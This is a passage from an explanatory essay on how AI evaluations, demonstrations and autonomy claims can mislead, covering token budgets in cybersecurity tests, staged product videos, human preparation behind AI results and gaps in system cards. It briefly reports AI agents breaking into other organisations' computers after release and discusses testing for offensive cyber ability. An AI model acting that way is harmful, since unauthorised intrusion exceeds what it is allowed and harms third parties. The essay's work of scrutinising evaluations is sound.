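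A restrictive scaffold or a small token budget can make a model look less capable than it is, which matters most in tests for dangerous abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular therefore gave models much larger budgets than usual on private cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rates kept rising up to AISI's limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

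Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points:

success at the larger budget ≈ success at the smaller budget + gain per doubling × number of doublings

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That would be an average gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the token budget doubles. A tester who stopped at 2 million tokens could wrongly conclude that the model was almost harmless. A larger run costs AISI only about $10 on average, but a full evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

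Small token budgets lower scores most on long tasks, because tasks that take people longer also tend to take agents more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the leading models' 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks rises from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget goes from 2.5 to 50 million tokens. Progress over the past year also looks faster with the larger budget, with a trend about 60% steeper. In AISI's tests of longer simulated attacks, Claude Mythos Preview's results were still improving at 100 million tokens.

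More tokens don't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that doubling the budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens made almost no difference to one model's score on Cybench, another set of cybersecurity tasks. On the tasks it failed, the model had reached the original limit only 19% of the time, so the limit could not explain most of the failures. METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, and its time horizon barely changed. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

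AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its work, for example by running a program, and less when it gets little feedback. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, agents typically wrote 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens in failed runs as in successful ones, which suggests that many kept working without finding out what was wrong.

Feedback also limits what the high scores can show about deployment. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested models on seven benchmarks with large budgets, and allowed up to 999 answers per attempt on the five outside cybersecurity. In one version of the test, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. The cybersecurity results came only from runs where the model received feedback on whether it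 had succeeded. A company's agent gets no such feedback on an ordinary repair unless the company already has a test that the repair must pass.

### Which scaffold should the score come from?

The right choice of scaffold depends on what the score is for. To compare models, testers should use the same scaffold and budget for all of them, and preferably repeat the test in several scaffolds in case one suits a particular model. Testing Claude in Claude Code against GPT in Codex is still useful, but it compares two products and can't show how much of the difference in scores is due to the models.

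The relevant score for deployment comes from a test on the scaffold people will use, with the same tools, limits and provider. A customer whose software keeps the model's reasoning between steps can learn more from a test that also keeps it than from one that discards it. A company that builds its own scaffold has to test it on the company's own tasks, and should include the staff time spent building it in the cost.

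A test for dangerous abilities should try several scaffolds with large budgets and report the best result, because an attacker can choose whichever scaffold works best. The best of several scores is partly due to luck, as with the private variants on Chatbot Arena, so testers should run the winning scaffold again on new tasks.

AISI uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold in its regular cybersecurity tests, although it knows that both lower the scores. Without the cap, the latest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon, and keeping the conditions fixed lets it compare new models with old ones. These scores are suitable for tracking progress but too low to use as an estimate of what an attacker could do. If a model's success rate is still rising at the largest token budget tested, even its highest score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

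## What do AI demonstrations leave out?

A benchmark score counts failed runs as well as successful ones, but people who make a demonstration can leave the failures out. Even a genuine recording therefore proves only that the system succeeded once, with the set-up and help it had that day. Anyone thinking of using the system also needs to know how often it fails, which other inputs it can handle, how long it takes, what it costs and what people did to help it.

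A demonstration video can leave out the failed attempts and human help behind a robot's success. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, a Social Science Research Council essay based on a year of research inside a robotics laboratory, describes a humanoid robot that failed for months to reach for a bottle and remove its cap. One night it succeeded, with a jittery, hesitant motion, and that success became one second of the demo video. Viewers would not see the earlier failures, or that engineers had guided the robot's movements by hand, arranged the space to suit its limits or done the work for it.

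### How much one good recording proves

Suppose that a robot opens the bottle on 20% of attempts, and that its makers film ten attempts and publish the best. If the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one good recording = 1 − (chance of failure)^(number of attempts) = 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

A robot that succeeds 90% of the time would almost certainly produce a good recording too. Suppose a viewer starts out thinking the two robots are equally likely to be the one on film, then sees one good recording. How much the recording should change the viewer's mind depends on how many attempts the makers filmed.

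| Attempts filmed | Chance of a good recording, 20% robot | Chance of a good recording, 90% robot | Chance that the viewer is watching the 90% robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 49% | 99.9% | 67% |
| 10 | 89% | almost 100% | 53% |

A success on the only attempt is fairly good evidence that the viewer is watching the better robot, but a success chosen as the best of ten attempts is hardly evidence at all, since it raises the viewer's estimate of that probability only from 50% to 53%.

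Selection has an even greater effect when a video cuts between scenes. If a video shows six different feats and the robot succeeds at each 20% of the time, it would complete all six in a single take about once in 15,600 attempts. If the makers film ten attempts at each feat, they have a 51% chance of getting at least one successful take of all six.

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, but failures may depend on the input. A robot that always opens one kind of bottle and never opens four other kinds also has a 20% success rate across the five. Its makers need only one take to film a success, and they could repeat it live as often as they liked. Repetition would show that the robot is reliable with that kind of bottle, but viewers would learn about the others only if somebody outside the team chose the bottle.

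### Real answers to different questions

On 6 December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which the AI appeared to hold a conversation while watching a person's hands. It identified drawings, interpreted gestures and spotted a sleight-of-hand trick, seemingly in real time. But Gemini was not responding to voice or video, according to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. Google confirmed that its staff had given the model typed prompts and still frames from the footage.

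Google had disclosed some of this. *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry* (Mon, 2024) reports that the video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout". The YouTube description mentioned the reduced delays, but viewers had to click "more" to read that. A blog post from the same day explained how Google had made the video, but the opening caption, which every viewer saw, mentioned only the shortening, which was the less important change.

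Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, told a conference the video was "completely real" because all the prompts and responses were real. Her defence and the criticism can both be right, because the video shows what Gemini could do with selected stills and a written question. Whoever picked the stills had already decided which moments mattered. The video gave no evidence that Gemini could identify those moments itself, as it would have to when following a live scene.

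The National Advertising Division, a US advertising watchdog, opened an inquiry into Google's video demonstrating Gemini. Google then voluntarily unlisted the video, as BBB National Programs announced in *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024).

A staged scene can mislead without any editing. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's review of technology fraud cases, describes a promotional video from the truck maker Nikola in which a prototype seemed to drive along a road. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, it was rolling downhill. Nikola agreed to pay a $125 million penalty in 2021 without admitting or denying the findings.

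### The operator out of sight

A Just Tech essay describes a technology conference where a speaker asked his humanoid robot for a hug and the robot embraced him. An operator with a virtual-reality headset, hidden from the audience, was controlling its every movement. The essay doesn't name the company. It also describes a race in which four engineers worked off camera to support one humanoid robot. Two held up a frame to catch it if it fell, and the other two steered it by keyboard and remote control.

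A remotely controlled demonstration can still be good evidence about the hardware. The hug showed that the robot's arms could close around a person under skilled control, but it gave no evidence that software could have decided where to put them. That ability is usually harder to achieve, and it is the one the audience applauded.

People may also stay involved once a product is in use. In early 2026, the chief safety officer of the driverless car company Waymo told the US Senate that remote operators in the Philippines step in when a car can't resolve a situation alone. Just Tech, citing a news report of the hearing, describes this as another example of autonomy as a performance.

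That comparison goes too far, because the person behind the hugging robot controlled all of it, whereas Waymo's operators help with the situations the car can't handle. How much their help matters depends on how often the car needs it and whether the car stays safe while it waits. The description given to the Senate would fit both a car that needs help on every trip and one that needs it once in 1,000 trips.

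### When hidden workers are the product

In the early 1770s Wolfgang von Kempelen exhibited a chess-playing machine, the Mechanical Turk, and opened it to show the clockwork inside, but a human player was hiding beneath the board. Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* connects this trick to modern companies that present human work as automation. Two of those companies have since faced legal action in the United States.

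Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 to build an app that would use AI to complete purchases on any shopping site, and the company raised over $42 million before it closed. The SEC sued him in April 2025. According to its *Complaint* (2025), he told an investor in February 2020 that the automated part of the process succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, although contract workers were completing virtually every order by hand at the time. In June 2021 an employee told him the automation rate was "essentially zero". Nate began using simple bots for a significant share of orders that autumn, but they could only handle websites they had been trained on.

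One investor's employee tested the app by buying something from an online shop, and the purchase went through. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave staff a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete their later orders promptly. If this is true, even a live test in which the investor chose the purchase could not show whether software or workers completed it. A better test would have been to place many orders at once from email addresses the company didn't recognise and compare their completion times with the ten seconds Saniger had claimed.

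Criminal prosecutors make similar allegations. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard that showed the automation rate and called the data a trade secret. The office notes that he is presumed innocent. He pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (December 2025). In June 2026 Quinn Emanuel described both cases as still in their early stages. Motions in the criminal case were due in September, and a conference was scheduled for 5 November. The firm considers this the first case over claims about AI to head towards a trial instead of a settlement.

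Presto Automation, which sells a voice system for drive-through restaurants, settled with the SEC. The agency's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025) found that the system used AI to turn customers' speech into text, but that in the first version based on Presto's own technology, workers in countries such as the Philippines and India then entered every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders.

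Presto nevertheless told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. The figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff and left out the workers abroad who typed in orders. An investor who misunderstood the rate would expect Presto to pay people to handle at most five orders in 100, when it was paying them to handle all 100, or about 70 with the later version. The difference affects the business as well as the technology, because the wage bill grows with every new restaurant.

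An accuracy figure would not have helped either, because it could include work done by humans. In January 2022 one Presto executive wrote to another that accuracy could reach 95% or more "with humans". A year later, another executive complained that investors were hearing about accuracy above 95% when the AI was "doing NONE of the work".

Presto accepted an order to stop such violations without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC (2025) imposed no penalty because the company had cooperated and taken corrective steps. *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025) reports that investors led by Remus Capital had bought the company's assets by then, and that the business continued as Presto Phoenix. Restaurant Business reports that the company has since raised more money, has customers including Taco John's and Hardee's, and aims to be in thousands of restaurants by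 the end of 2026. Its representative, Gupta, said order accuracy had improved but declined to give a number. Buyers would also need to know what share of orders the AI completes without human help, which an accuracy figure would not show.

### A disputed number of reviews

The facts are less clear for Amazon's Just Walk Out, which lets customers take goods from a shop and leave without going to a till. Scientific American recounts a report by The Information, a business news site, that more than 1,000 workers in India had trained the system's AI and manually reviewed some sales. An anonymous source said there were up to 700 human reviews per 1,000 transactions.

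Amazon disputed this account, telling Scientific American that "far fewer" people did such work than reported, but said it couldn't disclose numbers. An Amazon vice president wrote that human reviewers are common in any AI system where accuracy matters. The dispute drew attention again in 2024, when Amazon decided to replace Just Walk Out in its US Fresh grocery stores with carts that let customers scan their own shopping.

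Even if the figure of 700 is correct, it doesn't mean that people handled 70% of the sales. One difficult transaction could need several reviews, and labelling old footage to improve the AI doesn't change the customer's bill. To judge how automated the shop was, one would need to know how many bills depended on a person's decision, and neither the figure of 700 nor Amazon's reply provides that number.

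### What promotional videos disclose

The cases above became known because something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how typical they are. *Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising* (Zhu, Yao and Lupetti, 2026) covers a broader set of 53 promotional videos from August 2022 to July 2024. They advertise 29 generative AI products relevant to designers and other creative workers, from chatbots to image generators. The set consists of launch videos, trailers and general introductions, taken mostly from the companies' YouTube channels and chosen partly by number of views. It excludes tutorials and paid posts by influencers.

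The researchers divided the videos into 248 segments and labelled what each one showed, claimed or implied. Zhu, the first author, drew up an initial list of 67 labels from 20 of the videos. The team merged and grouped the labels, and Zhu applied the revised list to the rest. This produced six patterns of hype.

| Pattern | What it includes | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Mystifying AI | Hiding how it works, inflating results, omitting risks, calling it magic | 50 |
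| "Democratising" AI | Promising that anyone can use it, or that it frees workers from dull tasks | 23 |
| Prophesying | Promising a revolutionary future or promoting unfinished features | 16 |
| Humanising AI | Presenting it as a partner or companion | 15 |
| AI washing | Borrowing the reputation of ChatGPT, or making skewed comparisons | 11 |
| Fearmongering | Warning that people without the product will fall behind | 8 |

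The category that covers 50 of the 53 videos is very broad, and Zhu and colleagues say it is so common largely because few videos mention safety or legal compliance. The count therefore doesn't mean that 50 companies faked their results. Most videos mixed hype with useful information, and 17 gave technical details such as how the product works or which settings it used. The sample is small, Western and more than two years old, and another team might have drawn the categories differently.

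Zhu and colleagues found that one video listed technical details but sped up the generation process without saying so, and others left out the human decisions between one version of an output and the next. Some put "Screens simulated" in tiny print. Only four videos credited their output as unmodified, and the researchers could not verify those credits. Even an unmodified clip can be the best of 100 attempts, so they suggest labels such as "selected from 3 tries", which would give viewers the number of attempts needed for the calculation above.

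Zhu and colleagues did not test whether viewers would use the number. They analysed only the videos, and they leave the effects on viewers' expectations to future research. The legal cases offer only anecdotes. The SEC alleges that the test purchase left the investor's employee with the false impression that Nate's app worked as Saniger said. At Presto, a senior executive warned colleagues in October 2022 against using the term "automation rate" with customers, because it implied that nobody was supervising the system.

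These examples suggest that people assume a system works alone unless told otherwise, but they don't show how much a label would correct this assumption. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch the same robot video with no label, the label "best of ten attempts" or the label "remotely controlled", then ask how often they would expect the robot to succeed by itself in their own kitchen. If the "best of ten" group gave nearly the same answer as the group with no label, that disclosure would have done little good.

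### When one success is enough

Demonstrations have an advantage over benchmarks because somebody can make one as soon as a system does something new. Benchmarks take much longer to build, and nobody would vet problems on the scale of SWE-bench Verified for an ability that no system had yet shown. One jittery success after months of failure gave the engineers with the bottle evidence that the robot could do the task at all.

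A low success rate can also matter. If an agent breaks into a well-defended network on 1% of attempts, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting in. A recording of one genuine break-in would be a good reason to investigate, even if the people who made it had discarded 99 failures. Discarding failures also matters less when other people can check the result. Mathematicians can verify a proof without knowing how many wrong ones the AI produced first, although a buyer should ask how much the failed attempts cost.

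A demonstration becomes a small test if its makers announce the number of attempts in advance and show all of them. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. If all ten succeed, it runs from about 69% to 100%. Both intervals apply to inputs like the ones used in the demonstration.

Counting attempts still doesn't show whether people secretly helped the system. If the SEC's account of Nate is right, an investor could have made ten test purchases and seen all ten succeed. The investor would have learned more from the dashboard that Saniger allegedly kept from investors.

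## How much human preparation lies behind claims of autonomous work?

The SEC accuses Nate's founder of claiming automation where there was hardly any. By contrast, AI systems undisputedly did much of the work behind several prominent results of 2026, in which agents translated a large program, searched a DNA database and proved open mathematical conjectures. But people disagree about how much these results depended on human preparation, meaning the work people did before, during and after the AI's run. Anyone who hopes to repeat such a result will have to supply the same preparation or do without it.

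An engineer who gives an agent the broken login page can contribute in seven places:

1. Choosing the problem. She decides which fault to hand over, and may pick one she expects the agent to manage.
2. Supplying prior findings. She mentions that the fault appeared after last week's update.
3. Writing the specification. She states exactly which logins the page should accept.
4. Building the tests. She, or a colleague years earlier, writes the programs that try to log in without a password.
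5. Dividing the work. She has one agent look for the cause and another write the repair.
6. Steering midway. She notices that an agent is editing the wrong file and tells it so.
7. Selecting and checking the output. She compares three repairs, rejects two and tests the third.

One of these can outweigh the other six. If a single changed line in last week's update caused the fault, she did most of the diagnosis when she mentioned the update.

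### A million lines of code in 11 days

Bun is a program for running JavaScript. In July 2026 its co-founder, Jarred Sumner, published an account of how he had used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. In 11 days, 535,496 lines of Zig became about a million lines of Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which uses the project as an example in its guide to such translations.

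In the account quoted by Willison (2026), Sumner says he began the project as an experiment with an early version of a new model and didn't at first expect it to work. He hardly needed to write a specification because the Rust version of Bun had to do whatever the Zig version did. He also had a test suite with a million assertions (single checks that a result is right). The suite doesn't depend on the language of the program it tests, so it also worked on the Rust version.

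Organising the agents took a lot of engineering. Sumner used about 50 workflows, scripted loops that hand out tasks to agents and collect the results. When the main translation went too slowly, he split it into four parts with 16 copies of Claude working on each, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Every change had to pass two reviews meant to find fault with it. The translation was complete after two days, but none of it would compile into a working program. Claude then fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours.

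One engineer, Sumner, supervised the whole translation, and he had helped create the program. For most of the 11 days, and for some time afterwards, he read the workflows' output himself. When he found a problem, he had Claude change the loop that had caused it.

The new Bun is in use. On 19 July Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program on his computer and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices. Use on that scale is better evidence than a test score, because many people would notice if Bun stopped working.

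Another company could copy most of Sumner's method but might not have his tests. They made it possible to accept a million lines of code without reading them, which would take one person 2,000 hours, or about a working year, at 500 lines an hour. A company whose old program has few tests could get a translation just as quickly but have little idea whether it behaves like the original. Hiding a random fifth of the tests from the agents could show how much such a project depends on them. If the finished program also passed nearly all the hidden tests, it would probably behave well in similar places that no test covers.

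### The disputed enzyme system

Anthropic's biology laboratory announced its first finding on 23 September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude agents "with only high-level direction from our scientists". (CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.)

About 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 to examine more closely. One agent found a string of short repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for a protein that nobody had studied, in a layout similar to CRISPR's. Anthropic says its researchers only gave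 the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments, while the agents decided which leads to follow.

Even on this account, people did a good deal of the work. The laboratory had set out to find uncharacterised protein families in DNA data, and its team also works on training Claude in biology. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports. Claude seems to have been the first to recognise the repeats and the second protein as parts of a larger system. Nobody knows yet what that system does, and other scientists have not reviewed the results.

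The headlines differ mainly in their verbs: Claude "discovers" the enzyme system (Anthropic), "helped discover" it (The Indian Express) or "spotted" it (Hindustan Times). The summary of *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) describes the AI as working "mostly on its own". "Spotted" fits Anthropic's own account best, because an agent noticed an unexplained pattern during a search that people had set up.

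A few days later another possible contributor came forward. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a report from The New York Times, says that Mestre, a University of Copenhagen researcher, said his group had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. He also said that Anthropic's result matched the group's work. Anthropic disputes that its discovery depended on the group's findings.

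Both sides could be describing events honestly. What a scientist types into one conversation doesn't automatically reach other copies of Claude, but it could if Anthropic trained a later model on the conversation, or if somebody who knew of the work put a hint in the instructions. If neither happened, the agents found the system independently, which is also plausible, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had separately described a comparable system. Four years of earlier work would give the Copenhagen group a strong claim to have been first, but it wouldn't show that Claude copied anything.

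Anthropic could narrow this down by searching its training data for the Copenhagen group's findings and publishing the full instructions with the record of the agent that noticed the repeats. It could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before the group shared anything. If that model also found the repeats, Claude did not need the group's findings.

### Five Erdős problems for $220,000

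Mathematicians have raised the same doubts about proofs by AI. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) repeat mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that most of the evidence was not gathered under controlled conditions. Developers announce successes but not failures, and they often don't disclose the costs. Outsiders can't tell how much the developers' own mathematicians guided the model, or how much of a proof was already in the literature.

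Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark for Epoch AI deals with most of this by fixing the problems and the budget in advance. Bloom runs a website that catalogues the many hundreds of mathematical problems Paul Erdős posed. From the 652 still open, Bloom chose the 68 he considered hardest and most interesting. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

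People chose the problems and supplied the specification. Fifty of the 68 Lean statements came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked that they matched the original problems. The agent had mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers. It could also delegate parts of the work to other agents, but nobody helped it during the run. A checking program from the organisation that develops Lean accepted only a proof or disproof of the exact statement given.

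Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test in which five models each had one attempt at each of 68 problems, with at most $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different agent set-ups, and it solved three more. The table covers both kinds of attempt.

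| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's attempts at open Erdős problems cost over $220,000 in total, or at least $44,000 for each problem solved. It also failed in 172 attempts at other problems. A developer who published only the cheapest success could still truthfully announce that an AI had solved an open Erdős problem for $47. A mathematician who wants to try Astra on her own unsolved problem needs the cost that includes failed attempts, because she can't know in advance whether her problem is like number 74 or like the ones Astra never solved.

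The official score of 3% probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. An earlier OpenAI model's proof settling another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's standard library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

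Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's own page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, counting solutions by anyone and by any method. Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, sorted into 372 families of related results. An unreleased OpenAI model wrote nearly all the manuscripts. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, which suggests a success rate of about 9% if each family counts as one solved problem.

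OpenAI claims complete solutions for only 63% of the 372 successes and solutions of special cases for another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). That makes about 234 complete solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. The headline of Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) is therefore accurate, but the article's first paragraph overstates the result by describing OpenAI as announcing that its agents had solved "at least 372" problems.

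It's also unclear who chose the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model did more of the work than people assumed, but its success rate means less, because a model that sets its own questions can favour ones it can answer.

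OpenAI says that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises people to treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs.

A single prompt can contain a lot of human preparation, because somebody has to learn which instructions the model needs. Scientific American describes a prompt that OpenAI released with another proof. Its instructions, none of them mathematical, were to divide the work among as many as 64 agents, spend at least eight hours and not dismiss the problem just because nobody had solved it. Sutherland called most of the prompt scaffolding to get the model to make the necessary effort.

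OpenAI names some exceptions to its usual procedure, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In one, people edited the manuscript of a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, to make it easier to read.

The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most powerful subscription. If the model spent as long on each problem it failed to solve, including those failures raises the figure to about 32 hours per result (3 × 4,000 ÷ 372). OpenAI has not published the computing time for individual problems.

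### What mathematicians have found since

About 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times reports a lower figure, 127 of the 372 (34%), perhaps because OpenAI has kept adding proofs. Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. A person still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the original problem, as Bloom did for Epoch AI. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet done this for OpenAI's results.

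Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's later article credits outside experts. The 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this counts only those in which somebody found a fault within days, and the rest may contain faults that nobody has looked for.

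Few people have looked closely at more than a handful of the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, examined 30 in his field, thought seven of them relevant and found that only one had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some to contain serious errors. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop, whereas Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the manuscripts he read cited other authors better.

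Adamczewski and Bloom describe another test of AI mathematics, First Proof, in which two or three referees read each of 39 submissions. Checking all 722 manuscripts at that rate would take between 1,444 and 2,166 reviews, many of them of papers over 100 pages long. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on the results, but the model can write manuscripts much faster than mathematicians can read them.

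Engadget wrote that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had "confirmed" the breakthroughs. But according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group stresses that its involvement does not validate the results.

### Who did what

The table sorts the four cases by the seven places where people can contribute.

| | Bun port | Enzyme system | FrontierMath Erdős | 722 manuscripts |
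|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Sumner | Anthropic chose the search, agents chose the leads | Bloom | OpenAI posed about 4,000; how it chose them is not disclosed |
| Supplying prior findings | The complete Zig program | DNA database; role of the Copenhagen findings disputed | 476,000 papers | Not disclosed for most results |
| Writing the specification | The Zig program and Sumner's instructions | Anthropic's researchers | Public library and an AI pipeline, with checks by Bloom | Prompts not disclosed, except for ten |
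| Building the tests | Bun's existing test suite | Laboratory experiments by people | Lean's developers | Lean proofs for about 42% |
| Dividing the work | Sumner | About 950 agents, prompted by researchers | The agent | One agent for nearly every manuscript, OpenAI says |
| Steering midway | Sumner, on most days | None during the search, Anthropic says | None in the official run | None for nearly every manuscript, OpenAI says |
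| Selecting and checking | Reviews of every change; Sumner decided to adopt the code | Agents picked 20 candidates, people tested in the laboratory | Automatic check, all results published | Failed problems not disclosed |

People steered the Bun port much more than they steered Epoch AI's official run, and Sumner is open about this in his account. In both cases, the agents could use a program to check whether their work was right, but few jobs come with such a program.

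### When nobody has a test for the answer

Open-ended research usually has no test suite. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering for both questions, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

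People supplied the question here and judged the answer, but the agents had to decide what would count as a convincing answer. In the Zig and Lean work, the program and the formal statements already specified that. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and authors who have already answered a question in their own way may judge other answers harshly. Developers have also released stronger models since July. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that an agent that can do all the engineering in a project can also do the research.

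### Human researchers get help too

It may seem unfair to count human preparation against the AI, since people also build on the work of others. A human team translating Bun would have used the same Zig code and the same tests. A mathematician who settles an Erdős problem gets the credit for her proof, even though she didn't pose the problem and relies on other people's theorems, software and referees.

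This argument is largely right about credit. The fair comparison for Astra is a person with the same materials, and by that standard its two proofs in the official run are its own work. Adamczewski and Bloom add that solutions to open problems often combine known ideas in a new way, whether a person or an AI finds them, and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

But human researchers are also expected to acknowledge whose ideas they used. In August OpenAI published "a selection of ten results", as its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes them. One concerned a problem in group theory, and the mathematician Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that two recent papers by people had already made important progress on it. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in the paper, but he criticised the company's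 publicity, which he said was meant "to sound as impressive as possible".

A more serious dispute followed in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). As with the enzyme system, outsiders can't settle the matter without records that only the company holds.

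The comparison with human researchers also doesn't help much in predicting how an AI will perform elsewhere. A company without Bun's tests will have trouble repeating the port, no matter who deserves credit for the original.

### What developers would have to disclose

Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the advisory group had asked AI companies to name the model and publish the prompts and the computing used. OpenAI has done this only in part. Complete answers would fill several gaps in the table, but they would not show who chose the problems, what people told the model midway or how often it failed.

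To show how much human preparation lies behind a claim of autonomous work, a developer would have to publish the list of problems before the run begins and report the outcome of each, as Epoch AI does. It would also have to record every message a person sent to the agents and say which unpublished findings the model could have seen in training or in its instructions. If two groups claim the same idea, repeating the run without the disputed material would provide better evidence than a statement from either group.

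Such a repeat requires access to the model used for the manuscripts, and OpenAI has given no date for releasing it. Sutherland has asked for the list of roughly 3,600 problems that yielded no result, which OpenAI could publish much sooner. The list would let mathematicians see what kinds of problem the model cannot yet solve.

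## Why do system cards miss behaviour seen after release?

Most of what outsiders know about a developer's safety tests comes from the model's system card. Recent cards are long and often frank about the faults testers found. Even so, AI agents have done things that readers of the cards had little reason to expect, including breaking into other organisations' computers.

A system card can miss behaviour seen after release for five reasons. The developer may choose test prompts so hard that the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. It may test a different version of the product from the one it releases, or never test for the behaviour at all. Short tests of single agents can miss what happens in long runs or when many agents work at once. Finally, the product may change after release.

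### What the GPT-6 Astra card contains

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) when it launched the model on 3 September. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The earlier card is still a useful example because OpenAI wrote it after a serious incident and included work by several outside organisations.

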